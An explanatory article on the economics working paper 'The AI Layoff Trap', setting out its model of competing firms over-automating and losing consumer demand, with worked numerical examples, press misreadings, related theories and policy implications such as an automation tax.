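# The AI Layoff Trap: the Wharton and Boston University study of automation and consumer demand

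## The study and the ideas it uses

*The AI Layoff Trap* is a working paper in theoretical economics by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, first dated March 2026. Falk and Tsoukalas examine what happens when competing firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to replace workers who also buy what the firms sell. They argue that each firm will then automate more than is good for firms as a group, even if every manager understands the problem.

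*The AI Layoff Trap* argues that a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings but bears only a small part of the lost sales. The laid-off worker has less to spend, and that loss is spread over many firms. In *Economistas revelan cómo la IA afectará la economía y el empleo*, published on the Mexican news site SDP Noticias, Gutierrez (2026) described this as a race between companies that could end up "destruyendo el consumo" (destroying consumption).

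"The AI Layoff Trap" argues that if AI displaces workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them, it "risks eroding the very consumer ...". Under that condition, the paper claims, workers and owners both end up worse off than if firms had jointly held back, so the excess layoffs are a waste rather than a transfer from one group to the other. It also claims that more rivals and more capable AI increase the excess, and that falling wages, new firms, and most commonly proposed policies, such as a universal basic income, do not remove it. The paper recommends a tax on automation itself.

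### The authors and the versions

Falk is a research professor in the University of Pennsylvania's computer science department and directs the Crypto and Society Lab there, which works on the social uses of cryptography, according to TMCnet's *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap"* (2026), a reprint of Boston University's press release of 10 June. Tsoukalas is a professor of information systems at Boston University's Questrom School of Business (Boston University's page *Gerry Tsoukalas*). News reports tend to call the authors economists and credit the work to Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, but neither label fits very well. Tsoukalas is also a senior fellow at Wharton and has taught business analytics to its MBA students (the Wharton School's page *Gerry Tsoukalas*), which is probably where the Wharton label comes from. By November 2026 Tsoukalas also had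 a post in AI and management science at Oxford's Saïd Business School, according to *Gerry Tsoukalas*, a profile by Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou.

The two had worked together before, largely on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Much of Tsoukalas's other work uses compact mathematical models to study how firms, customers and investors respond to one another, including when an airline should overbook and how a start-up should sell tokens. *The AI Layoff Trap* applies the same kind of model to layoffs.

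*The AI Layoff Trap* exists in several versions. The first is dated 2 March 2026, although it cites web pages that the authors consulted on 20 March, and the fourth is dated 20 November 2026. A summary from Thailand, Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026), gives the date as 3 June, which may point to a revision in between. The claims have softened in at least one place. In March the authors wrote that "only" an automation tax could eliminate the excess, but the abstract that Ganz (2026) reproduced in August in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* omits that word. The model in that abstract has also become one of "a transitioning economy".

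### What the press made of it

News coverage may have given some readers a different picture of the study. The most dramatic version was The London Economic's *Economists publish mathematical proof that AI will destroy the economy* (30 April 2026), which also called the paper "peer-reviewed". It is a working paper, which economists circulate before a journal accepts the research. HRD's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, an article for personnel managers, correctly called it one in June. The Truth International's *AI study warns mass automation could trigger global economic collapse* also wrongly called it "peer-reviewed", but said in the same sentence that it was a theoretical model and not a prediction.

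Falk and Tsoukalas prove, in an appendix, that if firms and customers behave as the equations assume, firms automate past the point that would give them the highest joint profit. The phrase "mathematical proof" is half right, because their proofs cannot establish that the actual economy meets those assumptions. Falk and Tsoukalas also did not estimate the model from data. The numbers they use, such as seven firms and an AI that does a task for 30% of the wage, are illustrative.

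The London Economic also described a loop in which falling sales push firms into further layoffs, which reduce sales again. The March model has no such loop. It has a single period in which each firm decides once how much to automate, and the general level of customer spending does not affect that decision. Each firm compares what it saves by automating a task with its own share of the spending lost as a result. The newspaper also quoted the authors on a limit of "boundless productivity and zero demand". Taken literally, zero demand goes beyond their equations, in which some spending does not depend on wages and would remain even if every firm automated everything.

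Other outlets turned the model into a forecast. The headline of TechNews' *1.2 億勞工陷失業危機，學者示警：企業瘋搶 AI 恐引爆「裁員陷阱」* (2026), from Taiwan, has 120 million workers facing an unemployment crisis, a number with no counterpart in the model, which includes no estimate of job losses for any country or year. Gutierrez was careful in the text to speak of a mathematical model and of what AI could do, but the headline above it is in the future tense: how AI "afectará", will affect, the economy and jobs. (The caption under the photograph has the more cautious "afectaría", would affect.)

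Boston University described the result more modestly, calling it "a mechanism, not a verdict" in a press release on TMCnet. The release adds that detecting the effect would take more displacement than had occurred by then. On this account, the study identifies a weakness in how competitive markets respond to AI, but whether the effect is already happening is a separate empirical question.

### The economic ideas

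The argument uses half a dozen standard concepts, all of which have everyday counterparts.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Pollution is the usual example, and the podcast London Futurists used it in an episode about the paper. The price of a factory's goods leaves out the harm from its smoke, so the managers have little reason to reduce the smoke. In the layoff model, the corresponding harm is rivals' lost sales. This *demand externality* is the part of the lost spending that falls on other firms, which the automating firm therefore ignores.

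How much spending disappears depends on the *propensity to consume*, the share of any extra income that a person spends. A waiter who earns an extra $100 in tips and spends $80 of it has a propensity to consume of 0.8. As a first guess, the same waiter would spend $80 less after losing $100. Falk and Tsoukalas need a narrower measure, which can be called the *spending share*, the part of workers' income that goes to the firms in the model. Money that workers save or spend elsewhere was never these firms' revenue, so the firms do not lose it when workers lose their jobs.

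The next three ideas come from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A *Nash equilibrium* is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. For example, when everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. Everyone driving on the left would also be an equilibrium. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best whatever the others do. Fastening a seat belt is a fair example, because it protects the driver whether other drivers are careful or reckless.

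In a *prisoner's dilemma*, everyone has a dominant strategy, but everyone would be better off if nobody followed it. Suppose seven friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally, and each can add a lobster that costs $35 but that they value at only $20. Whoever orders one pays $5 of its price and gets $20 of enjoyment, a gain of $15 whatever the other six order. So all seven order lobster, and each pays $35 for something they value at $20, which leaves them $15 worse off than if nobody had ordered it. A friend who alone declined would be $30 worse off, having paid towards the other six lobsters and eaten none.

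Firms in the model are in a similar position to the diners. Each gets the full benefit of its own automation but bears only a fraction of the cost, and a firm that abstains still loses the customers its rivals have laid off. In the basic model, the abstaining firm survives but makes less profit than it could have. Some popular accounts, including one by London Futurists, add that competitors would drive it out of business, but the model doesn't need this assumption. The situation exactly matches the textbook prisoner's dilemma only when fitting AI into a firm gets no harder as automation spreads and each automated task removes more spending than it saves in costs. Otherwise, some automation is worthwhile for everyone, but firms automate too much.

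Falk and Tsoukalas put little faith in voluntary restraint because firms are in the position of the diners, not the drivers. Drivers who agree on a side of the road have every reason to keep to the agreement, but diners who promise to order modestly still gain $15 by breaking the promise, and they know this about each other. Reading the paper would therefore make little difference to what chief executives do. Falk and Tsoukalas write that "knowing this is not enough" for firms to stop.

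The remedy is a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm a decision does to others. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. If one more car in a crowded city centre costs the other drivers $8 in lost time, a charge of $8 makes its driver take that loss into account. People whose trips are worth more than the charge still drive, and the others stay away or take the bus. An automation tax based on this principle would likewise leave some automation in place.

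None of these ideas is new, and even their combination has precedents. Ganz, a political writer, recognised in the paper Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which rivalry forces each capitalist to take steps that make sense for one firm but undermine the conditions they all need. In development economics, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan in 1943, and later Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, argued that a poor country can fail to industrialise because a new factory's wages create customers for other factories, a benefit that its owner does not collect. The layoff trap is roughly the reverse of that argument, applied to the loss of wages. Falk and Tsoukalas add the application to AI, a formula for the size of the excess, and a comparison of policies to counter it.

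### Why economists usually expect workers to be reabsorbed

David Ricardo in 1821 and John Maynard Keynes in 1930 both discussed the fear that machines would leave workers without income. Most economists have nonetheless come to expect that displaced workers will find other work, and the standard modern explanation comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks. New technology takes over some tasks, which reduces the demand for labour (the *displacement effect*). It also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which raises the demand for labour again (the *reinstatement effect*). Spreadsheet software, for instance, took over much of the arithmetic that bookkeeping clerks did by hand, and created work for analysts who build financial models. If reinstatement keeps up with displacement, wages and spending recover and firms do not end up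 short of customers.

Falk and Tsoukalas grant that past transitions often did reabsorb workers in the end, at higher wages, and that building data centres and power plants for AI is already creating skilled jobs. They worry about the time in between, because new tasks can restore employment across a whole economy over decades while the people who lost their jobs stay poorer for years. They cite 1993 research by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan that found large and lasting earnings losses among such workers. They also suspect that AI differs from earlier machines because, as the press release on TMCnet puts it, AI may adapt to newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them. Unlike a spreadsheet, an AI system might learn to do the analyst's job. The reinstatement effect would then produce new tasks without much new work for people.

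This is a reasonable conjecture, and other economists share the worry about speed. On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's digital economy lab released a four-sentence open letter saying that institutions "must act now" on AI's economic effects. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The signatories thought AI might bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution "but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The risks included large-scale job losses, and the opportunities included major gains in living standards. They asked for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions", which is general enough for people who disagree about automation taxes to sign. The letter is therefore evidence of concern about displacement, but it doesn't endorse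 the layoff model.

Falk and Tsoukalas choose a number to represent how quickly laid-off workers will be reabsorbed, because their model cannot predict it. This number can be called the *income replacement rate*, and it is the share of a laid-off worker's lost wage that new work or government transfers make up. At 30%, the value in their illustrations, a worker who loses a wage of $1,000 a week gets $300 of it back. At 100%, the lost spending returns in full and the trap disappears. Above 100%, when workers move into better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too little, since each ignores the extra customers it creates for its rivals.

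## Why each firm automates more than suits firms as a group

The March version illustrates the trap with a running example of seven identical firms, each with one worker per task. A worker earns 1 per task, and AI could do the task equally well for 0.30. Amounts below are in units of that wage, so 0.05 means 5% of what a worker earns. The firms decide once, simultaneously, what share of their tasks to hand to AI. In the model, this share, the *automation rate*, is also the share of its workers that a firm lays off.

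### One firm's calculation

Replacing a worker with AI saves the firm 0.70, the *cost saving per task* (s). The laid-off worker loses a wage of 1, but new work or government transfers replace 30% of it (the income replacement rate, η), so the worker's income falls by 0.70. (The two 0.70 figures match by coincidence.) Workers spend half of their income on the seven firms' goods (the spending share, λ), so the firms together lose 0.35 in sales. This *demand loss per task* (ℓ) equals λ(1 − η) times the wage.

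In the model, firms with equal output get equal shares of total sales. The firm that laid off the worker therefore loses a seventh of the 0.35, or 0.05, and each of its six rivals loses the same amount. If nothing else mattered, the firm would automate everything, because 0.70 is far more than 0.05.

What holds it back is the *integration cost* (k), which measures how steeply the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises. The early tasks are easy to hand over and the later ones are harder. Fitting in one more task costs k times the share of tasks that the firm has already automated. With k at 1, a firm that has automated 20% of its tasks pays 0.20 to fit in the next one, and a firm at 60% pays 0.60. It pays to continue until this cost reaches the firm's own net gain from automating a task, which is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. So the firm automates 65% of its tasks. With N firms, the general formula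 is:

firm's automation rate = (s − ℓ/N)/k

The automation rate is the share of its tasks that a firm automates, so it must be between 0 and 1. If the formula gives a negative number, the rate is 0, and if it gives a number above 1, the rate is 1.

### Why foresight does not help

A manager might be expected to reason differently after realising that the other six firms are about to do the same. The firm's profit shows why that makes no difference. If a is the firm's own automation rate, its profit per task changes, compared with a world without any automation, by

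(s − ℓ/N)a − (k/2)a² − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of the rivals' automation rates)

The middle term adds up the integration costs. The last term is the damage that rivals' layoffs do to the firm's sales. It may be large, but the firm cannot reduce it because the firm's own rate does not appear in it.

If the firm's six rivals automate nothing, its best rate is 65%, which raises its profit by 0.211 per task. If all six automate 65% of their tasks, their layoffs cost the firm 0.195 per task whatever it does. Its best rate is still 65%, which leaves its profit 0.016 per task higher than if no firm automated. If it automated nothing, it would bear the whole loss of 0.195. Even a manager who perfectly foresaw the lower sales would therefore automate just as much. This makes 65% a dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is for every firm to choose it.

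In the model, a firm's best automation rate is the same whatever its rivals do, partly because of simplifying assumptions. Each layoff removes the same amount of spending however many came before it, and weak sales do not change what a firm saves by automating a task. If AI also raised output per task, for example, a firm's best rate would depend on its rivals' choices, though firms would still ignore the sales their layoffs take from one another.

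### What a single owner would do

Suppose that one person owned all seven firms. This owner would face the same cost saving and the same integration cost, but would feel the full 0.35 of lost sales from every layoff. It would pay to automate only until the integration cost reached 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35, so the owner would stop at 35%. This is the *cooperative optimum*, the rate that gives the firms the highest total profit:

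cooperative optimum = (s − ℓ)/k

The same limits of 0 and 1 apply. When both rates lie between those limits, the rate firms choose exceeds the rate that would suit them jointly by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. This gap, the *over-automation wedge*, is 0.30 in the example, or 30 percentage points. It would be zero with only one firm, and it widens as the number of firms grows. It does not depend on the cost saving, because cheaper AI raises both rates by the same amount.

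When all seven firms automate 35% of their tasks, the optimum for the group, any one of them can raise its profit by 0.045 per task by moving to 65%. This reduces each rival's profit by 0.015 per task. If all seven do this, each gains 0.045 from its own automation but loses 0.090 from the other six firms' automation, leaving it 0.045 per task worse off than at the optimum.

When firms go from automating 35% of their tasks to 65%, each firm's wage bill falls by 0.30 per task, but it spends 0.09 more on AI and 0.15 more on integrating it. Its costs therefore fall by only 0.06 per task, while its sales fall by 0.105.

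| | No automation | Cooperative optimum | What firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit per task | 0 | +0.061 | +0.016 |
| Worker income, as a share of its starting level | 1 | 0.755 | 0.545 |

The lost profit equals k/2 times the square of the wedge, so halving the wedge would remove three-quarters of the loss. Just above 35% automation, automating an extra task barely reduces the firms' combined profit, but the last task before 65% reduces it by 0.30.

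Workers lose much more than owners do. Their income is 28% lower when firms automate 65% of tasks than at the optimum. The owners' percentage loss depends on how much the firms sell to customers whose spending does not depend on these wages. Falk and Tsoukalas set these sales at 10 in their charts, which makes profit about 4.5% lower if each firm has one unit of tasks.

The claim that both owners and workers lose is a comparison with the optimum, where 35% of tasks are automated. Compared with no automation, owners in the example are slightly better off and workers have lost nearly half their income. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that shrinking profits during mass layoffs would be the sign of the trap. In their own example, profits would rise until 35% of tasks were automated and then lose most of that gain, but they would never fall below their starting level.

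### When it is a prisoner's dilemma

Firms can also end up worse off than if AI had never arrived. This is clearest when integration costs nothing (k = 0). Firms then have no reason to stop partway, so each automates either everything or nothing.

In an example with ten firms, automating a task saves a firm 0.30 and reduces total demand by 0.50. These numbers would fit an AI that costs 70% of the wage, and workers who spend half their income on the firms' products and replace none of their lost income if they are laid off. The firm that automates the task bears a tenth of the lost sales, or 0.05, so it gains 0.25. The table gives one firm's change in profit per task, compared with when no firm automates.

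| One firm's choice | The other nine automate nothing | The other nine automate everything |
|---|---|---|
| Automate nothing | 0 | −0.45 |
| Automate everything | +0.25 | −0.20 |

Automating leaves a firm 0.25 better off in both columns. All ten firms therefore automate everything, and each ends up 0.20 per task worse off than when it began. A monopolist would have kept its workers, because it would have lost the whole 0.50 to save 0.30. Two firms would be enough to create the trap, since each would lose only 0.25 to save 0.30.

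Popular accounts tend to describe something like this version, which is the easiest to explain, but it requires the demand loss to exceed the cost saving. With the spending share and income replacement rate of the running example, the loss is larger only if AI costs more than 65% of the wage. If AI costs 30% of the wage and installing it is free, each firm saves 0.70 per task and loses 0.35 when every firm automates, so all the owners gain and there is no dilemma.

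The condition is easier to meet when workers spend more of their income on the firms in question. If they spent 80% of it there, AI would have to cost more than 44% of the wage, and if they spent all of it there, more than 30%. The dilemma is therefore more likely for a group of firms that makes most of what workers buy than for one industry. For any given spending share, it arises only if AI is not too much cheaper than the workers it replaces, so the paper's warning may stop applying if AI keeps getting cheaper, as it is expected to.

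Integration costs make owners more likely to lose from automation. With k at 1 and seven firms, profits fall below their starting level once AI costs more than 35% of the wage, because firms spend much of what they save on fitting the AI in. At a cost of 40%, firms would automate 55% of their tasks and their profits would end up 0.014 per task below the starting level. The running example puts the cost of AI at 30%, just under the threshold, so profits stay above their starting level. Falk and Tsoukalas chose their numbers for illustration, and a small change in them could determine whether owners gain or lose from AI.

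### When AI is cheap and easy to install

A lower integration cost makes the excess worse, as the formula for the wedge implies, but only until firms run out of tasks to automate. The next table varies the integration cost and keeps everything else in the running example fixed.

| Integration cost (k) | What firms choose | Cooperative optimum | Wedge (percentage points) | Profit lost per task | Worker income |
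|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.5% | 17.5% | 15 | 0.023 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 30 | 0.045 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 100% | 54% | 46 | 0.069 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 70% | 30 | 0.023 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

When integration difficulty falls to 0.65, the firms automate every task. As it falls further, the level of automation that is best for the firms as a group keeps rising. At 0.35 or below, a single owner of all the firms would automate every task too. The gap between the two levels is then gone, so there would be no waste by the owners' measure, even though workers live on 30% of their former income.

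This limits the claim that over-automation harms both sides. The March version states it for any positive integration cost, provided there are enough firms for automation to be profitable. The running example with k at 0.30 is a counterexample, because firms choose a 100% automation rate, which is also best for owners. The mistake is easy to fix by requiring the cooperative optimum to be below 100%. An appendix already lists the conditions under which each rate lies between 0 and 100%.

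The political consequence is harder to fix. Much of the paper's appeal is the idea that limiting automation is in everyone's interest, so owners who understood their position would welcome a rule that bound them all. If AI is cheap and easy to install, owners would have no reason to welcome such a rule, because they would gain from every layoff even after losing some customers. Workers would lose, and appealing to owners' joint interest could not prevent it.

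Falk and Tsoukalas do not estimate the integration cost, so it is hard to say which case is more realistic. Fitting AI into a large organisation may well be expensive for years, but full automation will probably suit owners in more cases as AI gets cheaper. If the price of AI fell from 30% to 10% of the wage, full automation would suit owners at any integration cost up to 0.55, up from 0.35. Progress in AI could therefore turn a shared problem into an ordinary conflict over who gets what.

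### A planner who also counts workers

The cooperative optimum is the best outcome for owners. It gives no weight to the income that workers lose, except through what they would have spent on the firms' goods. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore also consider a planner who puts a weight μ on workers' income and 1 − μ on profits. The gap between what firms choose and what this planner wants has two parts:

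- a demand part, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is the wedge already described
- a distributional part, μ(1 − η)w/((1 − μ)k), where w is the wage

The demand part arises because each firm ignores how its automation reduces other firms' sales. Firms also ignore the income workers lose, which creates the distributional part. That part would be just as large if one company owned the whole industry.

If μ is 0.2, a dollar of workers' income counts a quarter as much as a dollar of profit, and the planner would choose an automation rate of 17.5% in the running example. The gap of 47.5 percentage points is made up of 30 points for lost sales and 17.5 for workers' incomes. If μ is one third, a worker's dollar counts half as much as an owner's, and the planner would allow no automation at all.

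This result is surprisingly strict for a planner who still favours owners. It follows from the first automated task, from which owners as a group gain 0.35 (the saving of 0.70 minus lost sales of 0.35) and a worker loses 0.70. Owners could not fully compensate the worker even if they handed over their entire gain. On these numbers, the cooperative optimum of 35% leaves owners and workers worse off in total.

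However, the model's count of gains and losses leaves out the benefit of lower prices. Its firms make the same quantity of goods whether people or AI do the work, so prices fall when customers spend less. With the values in the charts and one unit of tasks per firm, prices are about 6% lower at 65% automation than at 35%. Anyone who still has an income can buy the same goods for less, but neither workers' income nor profits include that gain. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge something similar for AI that produces more per task, saying that their measure understates the benefit of lower prices.

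Buyers save exactly what firms lose in sales, since a lower price for the same goods moves money from sellers to buyers. Once those savings are counted, the first automated task gives owners 0.35 and buyers 0.35 and costs a worker 0.70, so it breaks even. Every later task makes a loss because of the integration cost. Automation still looks wasteful in the example because firms pay for AI and its installation while people who could do the work are largely idle. On this reading, profits fall because customers are missing, but society as a whole loses because workers are idle. A policy that protected sales without finding work for anyone would therefore help the firms and leave most of the waste in place.

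### Earlier theories

A *pecuniary externality* is an effect that reaches others only through prices. Economists usually do not consider it wasteful, because one side gains what the other loses. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) identify a situation in which it is wasteful, and reach a conclusion similar to Falk and Tsoukalas's in a different way.

Their model has a single representative firm, so no rivals lose sales. When the firm automates an occupation, wages there fall. Workers can move to another occupation, but they have to wait for an opportunity, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and lose some of the value of their skills. They expect to earn more later and would like to borrow until then, but lenders limit how much they can borrow. The firm automates too fast because it compares present and future profits at the market interest rate, without considering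 that its displaced workers are short of money in the early years.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted a fuller version to United States data, including how wages in different occupations have changed since 1980. Half of the transition to automation takes 16 years without intervention and 22 years under their best policy. The tax that slows it starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

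These effects are small beside the numbers in the layoff model, and some people lose from the policy. But Beraja and Zorzi checked their model against data, so its results are a more sober guide to how much is at stake in a transition like those of recent decades. The results also show that the case for slowing automation does not depend on firms running short of customers. In their model, a government that could fully relieve displaced workers' borrowing problems would not need to tax automation, although they doubt that governments can do this. In the layoff model, by contrast, easier borrowing would help only to the extent that it kept workers spending at the firms that had lost them as customers.

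Theories of industrialisation, in which one factory's wages become another's sales, are closer to the argument of *The AI Layoff Trap*. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) treats the big push as a move from a bad equilibrium, in which nobody invests, to a good one, in which everybody does. A government might bring about this move by convincing investors that the others will invest, which gives each a reason to do the same.

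The layoff model has no better equilibrium for firms to move to. A firm that was certain its rivals would hold automation to 35% would still choose 65%. The same logic holds in the optimistic case, where laid-off workers find better-paid jobs and firms automate too little. Each firm would benefit if its rivals automated more and so created more well-paid customers, but expecting them to do so gives it no reason to automate more itself. The model thus links firms through customer spending, as the big push does, but their incentives are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

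Ganz, writing in Unpopular Front, adds to the comparison with Marx by drawing on John Maynard Keynes and James Crotty, an economist who combined Marx's and Keynes's ideas. Keynes's point is that wages are a cost to one business and an income that people spend at others, so a wage cut that helps one firm can hurt them all when every firm makes it. This is almost exactly the demand externality. Keynes, however, was concerned with the whole economy, including how weak sales lead to further layoffs, a loop that the March model leaves out.

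Crotty's idea of "competitively coerced investment" fits the layoff model less well. In his account, firms spend heavily on a new technology because they fear what will happen if their competitors adopt it first, even when they suspect that it is overpriced or will leave the industry with too much capacity. That may better describe how some companies decide to buy AI, but it makes each firm's decision depend on what it thinks its rivals will do. In the layoff model, each firm knows exactly how much AI will save it and automates because doing so is profitable, whether or not its rivals automate. If fear of rivals is the stronger motive in practice, a credible sign that others were slowing down might do more good than Falk and Tsoukalas allow.

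Ganz finds the proposed tax "kind of milquetoast" for a problem of this depth and would prefer society to coordinate investment. The model partly supports the complaint. A tax that corrected only the demand part of the gap would reduce automation in the running example to 35%. Workers would still have lost about a quarter of their income, while owners would be as well off as automation could make them, provided that the government returned the tax revenue to the firms. Anyone who also wanted to address the distributional part could do so with a higher tax or payments to the people laid off. The model gives no reason to think that coordinating investment would work better than either.

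## Competition, better AI, falling wages and new firms

Economists usually expect competition, better technology, flexible wages and new firms to reduce waste. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Falk and Tsoukalas examine whether any of these would bring automation down to the cooperative optimum. In the third version, dated 3 June, they concluded that more competition and "better" AI "amplify the excess", and that falling wages and free entry "cannot eliminate it". In the fourth, they claim only that more competition and better AI can amplify the excess, and that falling wages and free entry need not eliminate it. The newer wording is closer to what their proofs support.

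### The number of firms

In the running example, automating a task removes 0.35 in sales, and the firms share this loss equally. A monopolist would bear all of it, each of two firms would bear 0.175, and each of a hundred firms would bear 0.0035. The cooperative optimum is 35% in every row of this table.

| Number of firms | What firms choose | Wedge (percentage points) | Change in profit per task since before AI |
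|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 | +0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 | +0.046 |
| 7 | 65% | 30 | +0.016 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 34.7 | +0.001 |

The wedge cannot exceed 35 points, however many firms there are. It reaches half of that with two firms and most of it with seven. Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries, but on these numbers an industry with a hundred firms would automate only about five points more than one with seven. The effect would therefore be easier to find in data by comparing near-monopolies with all other industries.

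Competition can also determine whether firms automate at all. No firm automates if the number of firms is at or below a threshold, which is the demand loss per task divided by the cost saving (ℓ/s). Suppose that AI costs 60% of the wage, workers spend all their income at these firms, and nothing replaces a lost wage. Automating a task then saves 40% of the wage and removes sales equal to the whole wage, so the threshold is 2.5. Because the firms share the lost sales equally, a firm that automates a task in a two-firm industry would lose 50% of the wage, more than it saves, but with three firms it would lose only 33% and would start to automate. The threshold falls as AI gets cheaper, and if AI cost nothing, it would be at most one, so any industry with two or more firms would automate.

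The hosts of London Futurists concluded from this that people who want to hold back automation might be better off with "monopoly-ridden economies". That follows from the formula, but the monopolist in the formula produces as much as the separate firms did, whereas monopolies are usually criticized for producing less and charging more.

The model is badly suited to judging that complaint, because its customers spend a set total whatever the price. If a monopolist could choose its output, it would do better to shut a task down than to automate it, so workers would lose their jobs without any AI. Shutting the task down would save the whole wage of 1 and lose 0.35 in sales, and the remaining goods would sell for more. Real customers buy less when prices rise, so a real monopolist would cut output far less, but the example shows that the model's results depend heavily on holding output fixed.

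A monopoly would also have to be enormous to automate much less, because a firm's incentive to hold back depends on its share of everything workers spend. In the running example, seven firms split half of workers' income, so each receives about 7%, which is already far more than almost any real company takes in. A monopolist in an industry that received 5% of workers' income would lose only 0.035 in sales per automated task, so it would automate 66.5% of its tasks, slightly more than the seven competitors do. It would stop at 35% only if it received half of workers' income.

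Smaller mergers would help less. If three of the seven firms merged, the merged firm would automate 55% of its tasks, while the other four would stay at 65% and benefit from the merged firm's lower automation. Customers would also risk losing what Ganz lists as the orthodox benefits of competition, including cheaper products and better technology. The number of firms is therefore more useful as an explanation of excessive automation than as something for governments to reduce.

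### AI that produces more per task

Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a worker, such as coding agents and customer service bots that get through more work than people do. A firm that automates then has more to sell. Since customers spend a set total, which firms divide in proportion to their output, the extra output takes sales from rivals. This gives each firm a further reason to automate:

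k × automation rate = s − ℓ/N + market-share gain

If an automated task produces φ units and a worker produces 1, the market-share gain is d(φ − 1)(1 − 1/N)/(1 + (φ − 1)a), where d is customers' total spending per task and a is the automation rate.

Suppose AI produces 20% more than a worker, and outside demand, the spending that does not depend on these workers' wages, is 0.5 per task. At 65% automation, automating one more task would win a firm about 0.12 in sales from its rivals, so each firm keeps going until it has automated about 76% of its tasks. But all seven firms do the same, so they all produce more and each still gets a seventh of what customers spend. "The AI Layoff Trap" calls this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

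The cooperative optimum stays at 35% because a single owner of all seven firms would have no rivals to take sales from. Cheaper AI, by contrast, raises both rates equally as long as neither reaches 100%.

| | Running example | AI cost falls from 0.30 to 0.20 | AI produces 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| What firms choose | 65% | 75% | 76% |
| Cooperative optimum | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Wedge (percentage points) | 30 | 30 | 41 |
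| Change in profit per task since before AI | +0.016 | +0.056 | −0.023 |
| Worker income, as a share of its starting level | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

In the last two columns, firms automate about three-quarters of their tasks and workers do about equally badly. Owners gain from the cheaper AI but would be better off if the more productive AI had never been invented. The claim that "better AI makes the problem worse" therefore holds when AI raises output, but not when it lowers cost, unless the lower cost leads firms to automate all their tasks. The June version corrects the March claim that over-automation always harms both sides, and adds that a gap that closes because both rates have reached 100% does not mean that all is well.

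It is not always obvious which kind of improvement a new AI system brings. If a bot can handle twice as many calls but customers ring as often as before, the company needs half as many bots, so its AI becomes cheaper but its output does not double. The Red Queen effect occurs only if firms can sell the additional output by taking customers from one another. It is also stronger in bigger markets, where a given share is worth more. The charts in "The AI Layoff Trap" use an outside demand that comes to 1.43 per task if each firm has one unit of tasks. At that level of demand, the same 20% improvement would raise automation to about 89%.

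The firms do not automate more when their rivals do, although "The AI Layoff Trap" describes them as being in an "arms race". A firm with the more productive AI would choose an automation rate of about 80% if its six rivals automated nothing, and 76% if they all chose 76%. Rivals' automation slightly weakens a firm's motive to automate, because customers have less to spend and each extra unit brings in a smaller part of that spending.

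The result relies on the assumption that total spending does not depend on how much firms produce. If more or better goods led customers to spend more, a joint owner would also gain from productive AI, and the cooperative optimum would rise. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this can happen. It studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into its sellers' business software in 2024. The study compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after adoption, focusing on sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly because the number of orders rose by 47.0%.

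To test whether adopters had merely taken those orders from competitors, as the Red Queen effect would suggest, Barwick and colleagues looked at whole product categories. In categories where buyers and sellers had previously found it harder to get good information about each other, sales by existing firms rose, more firms entered and more new products appeared. They conclude that AI enlarged these markets rather than just moving sales between sellers.

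This is evidence against the claim that market-share gains cancel, but it isn't conclusive. Some of the platform's additional sales may have come from shops elsewhere, in which case those gains would still cancel across the wider market. The AI also helped small sellers reach customers, which is different from replacing their staff. Adopters spent less staff time per order, but with 47% more orders, time per order would have to fall by about a third before total staff time fell. The study shows that AI can increase sales in a market, but it doesn't test the layoff model's scenario, in which many customers have lost their wages.

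### Falling wages

The running example keeps the wage at 1 however many people lose their jobs. In practice, laid-off workers compete for the remaining jobs, which might push wages down until people are again better value than AI. The model builds on work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which this fall in wages is an important way for the labour market to correct itself.

A lower wage reduces both the benefit and the harm of automating a task. If the wage halved, the demand loss would halve from 0.35 to 0.175, because workers who earn less have less spending to lose. The cost saving would fall further, from 0.70 to 0.20, because the cost of AI would stay the same. Firms would therefore automate less, and it would take more competitors before any of them automated. At a wage of 0.40, the threshold is 1.4 firms, so a monopolist would keep all its workers but two competing firms would not.

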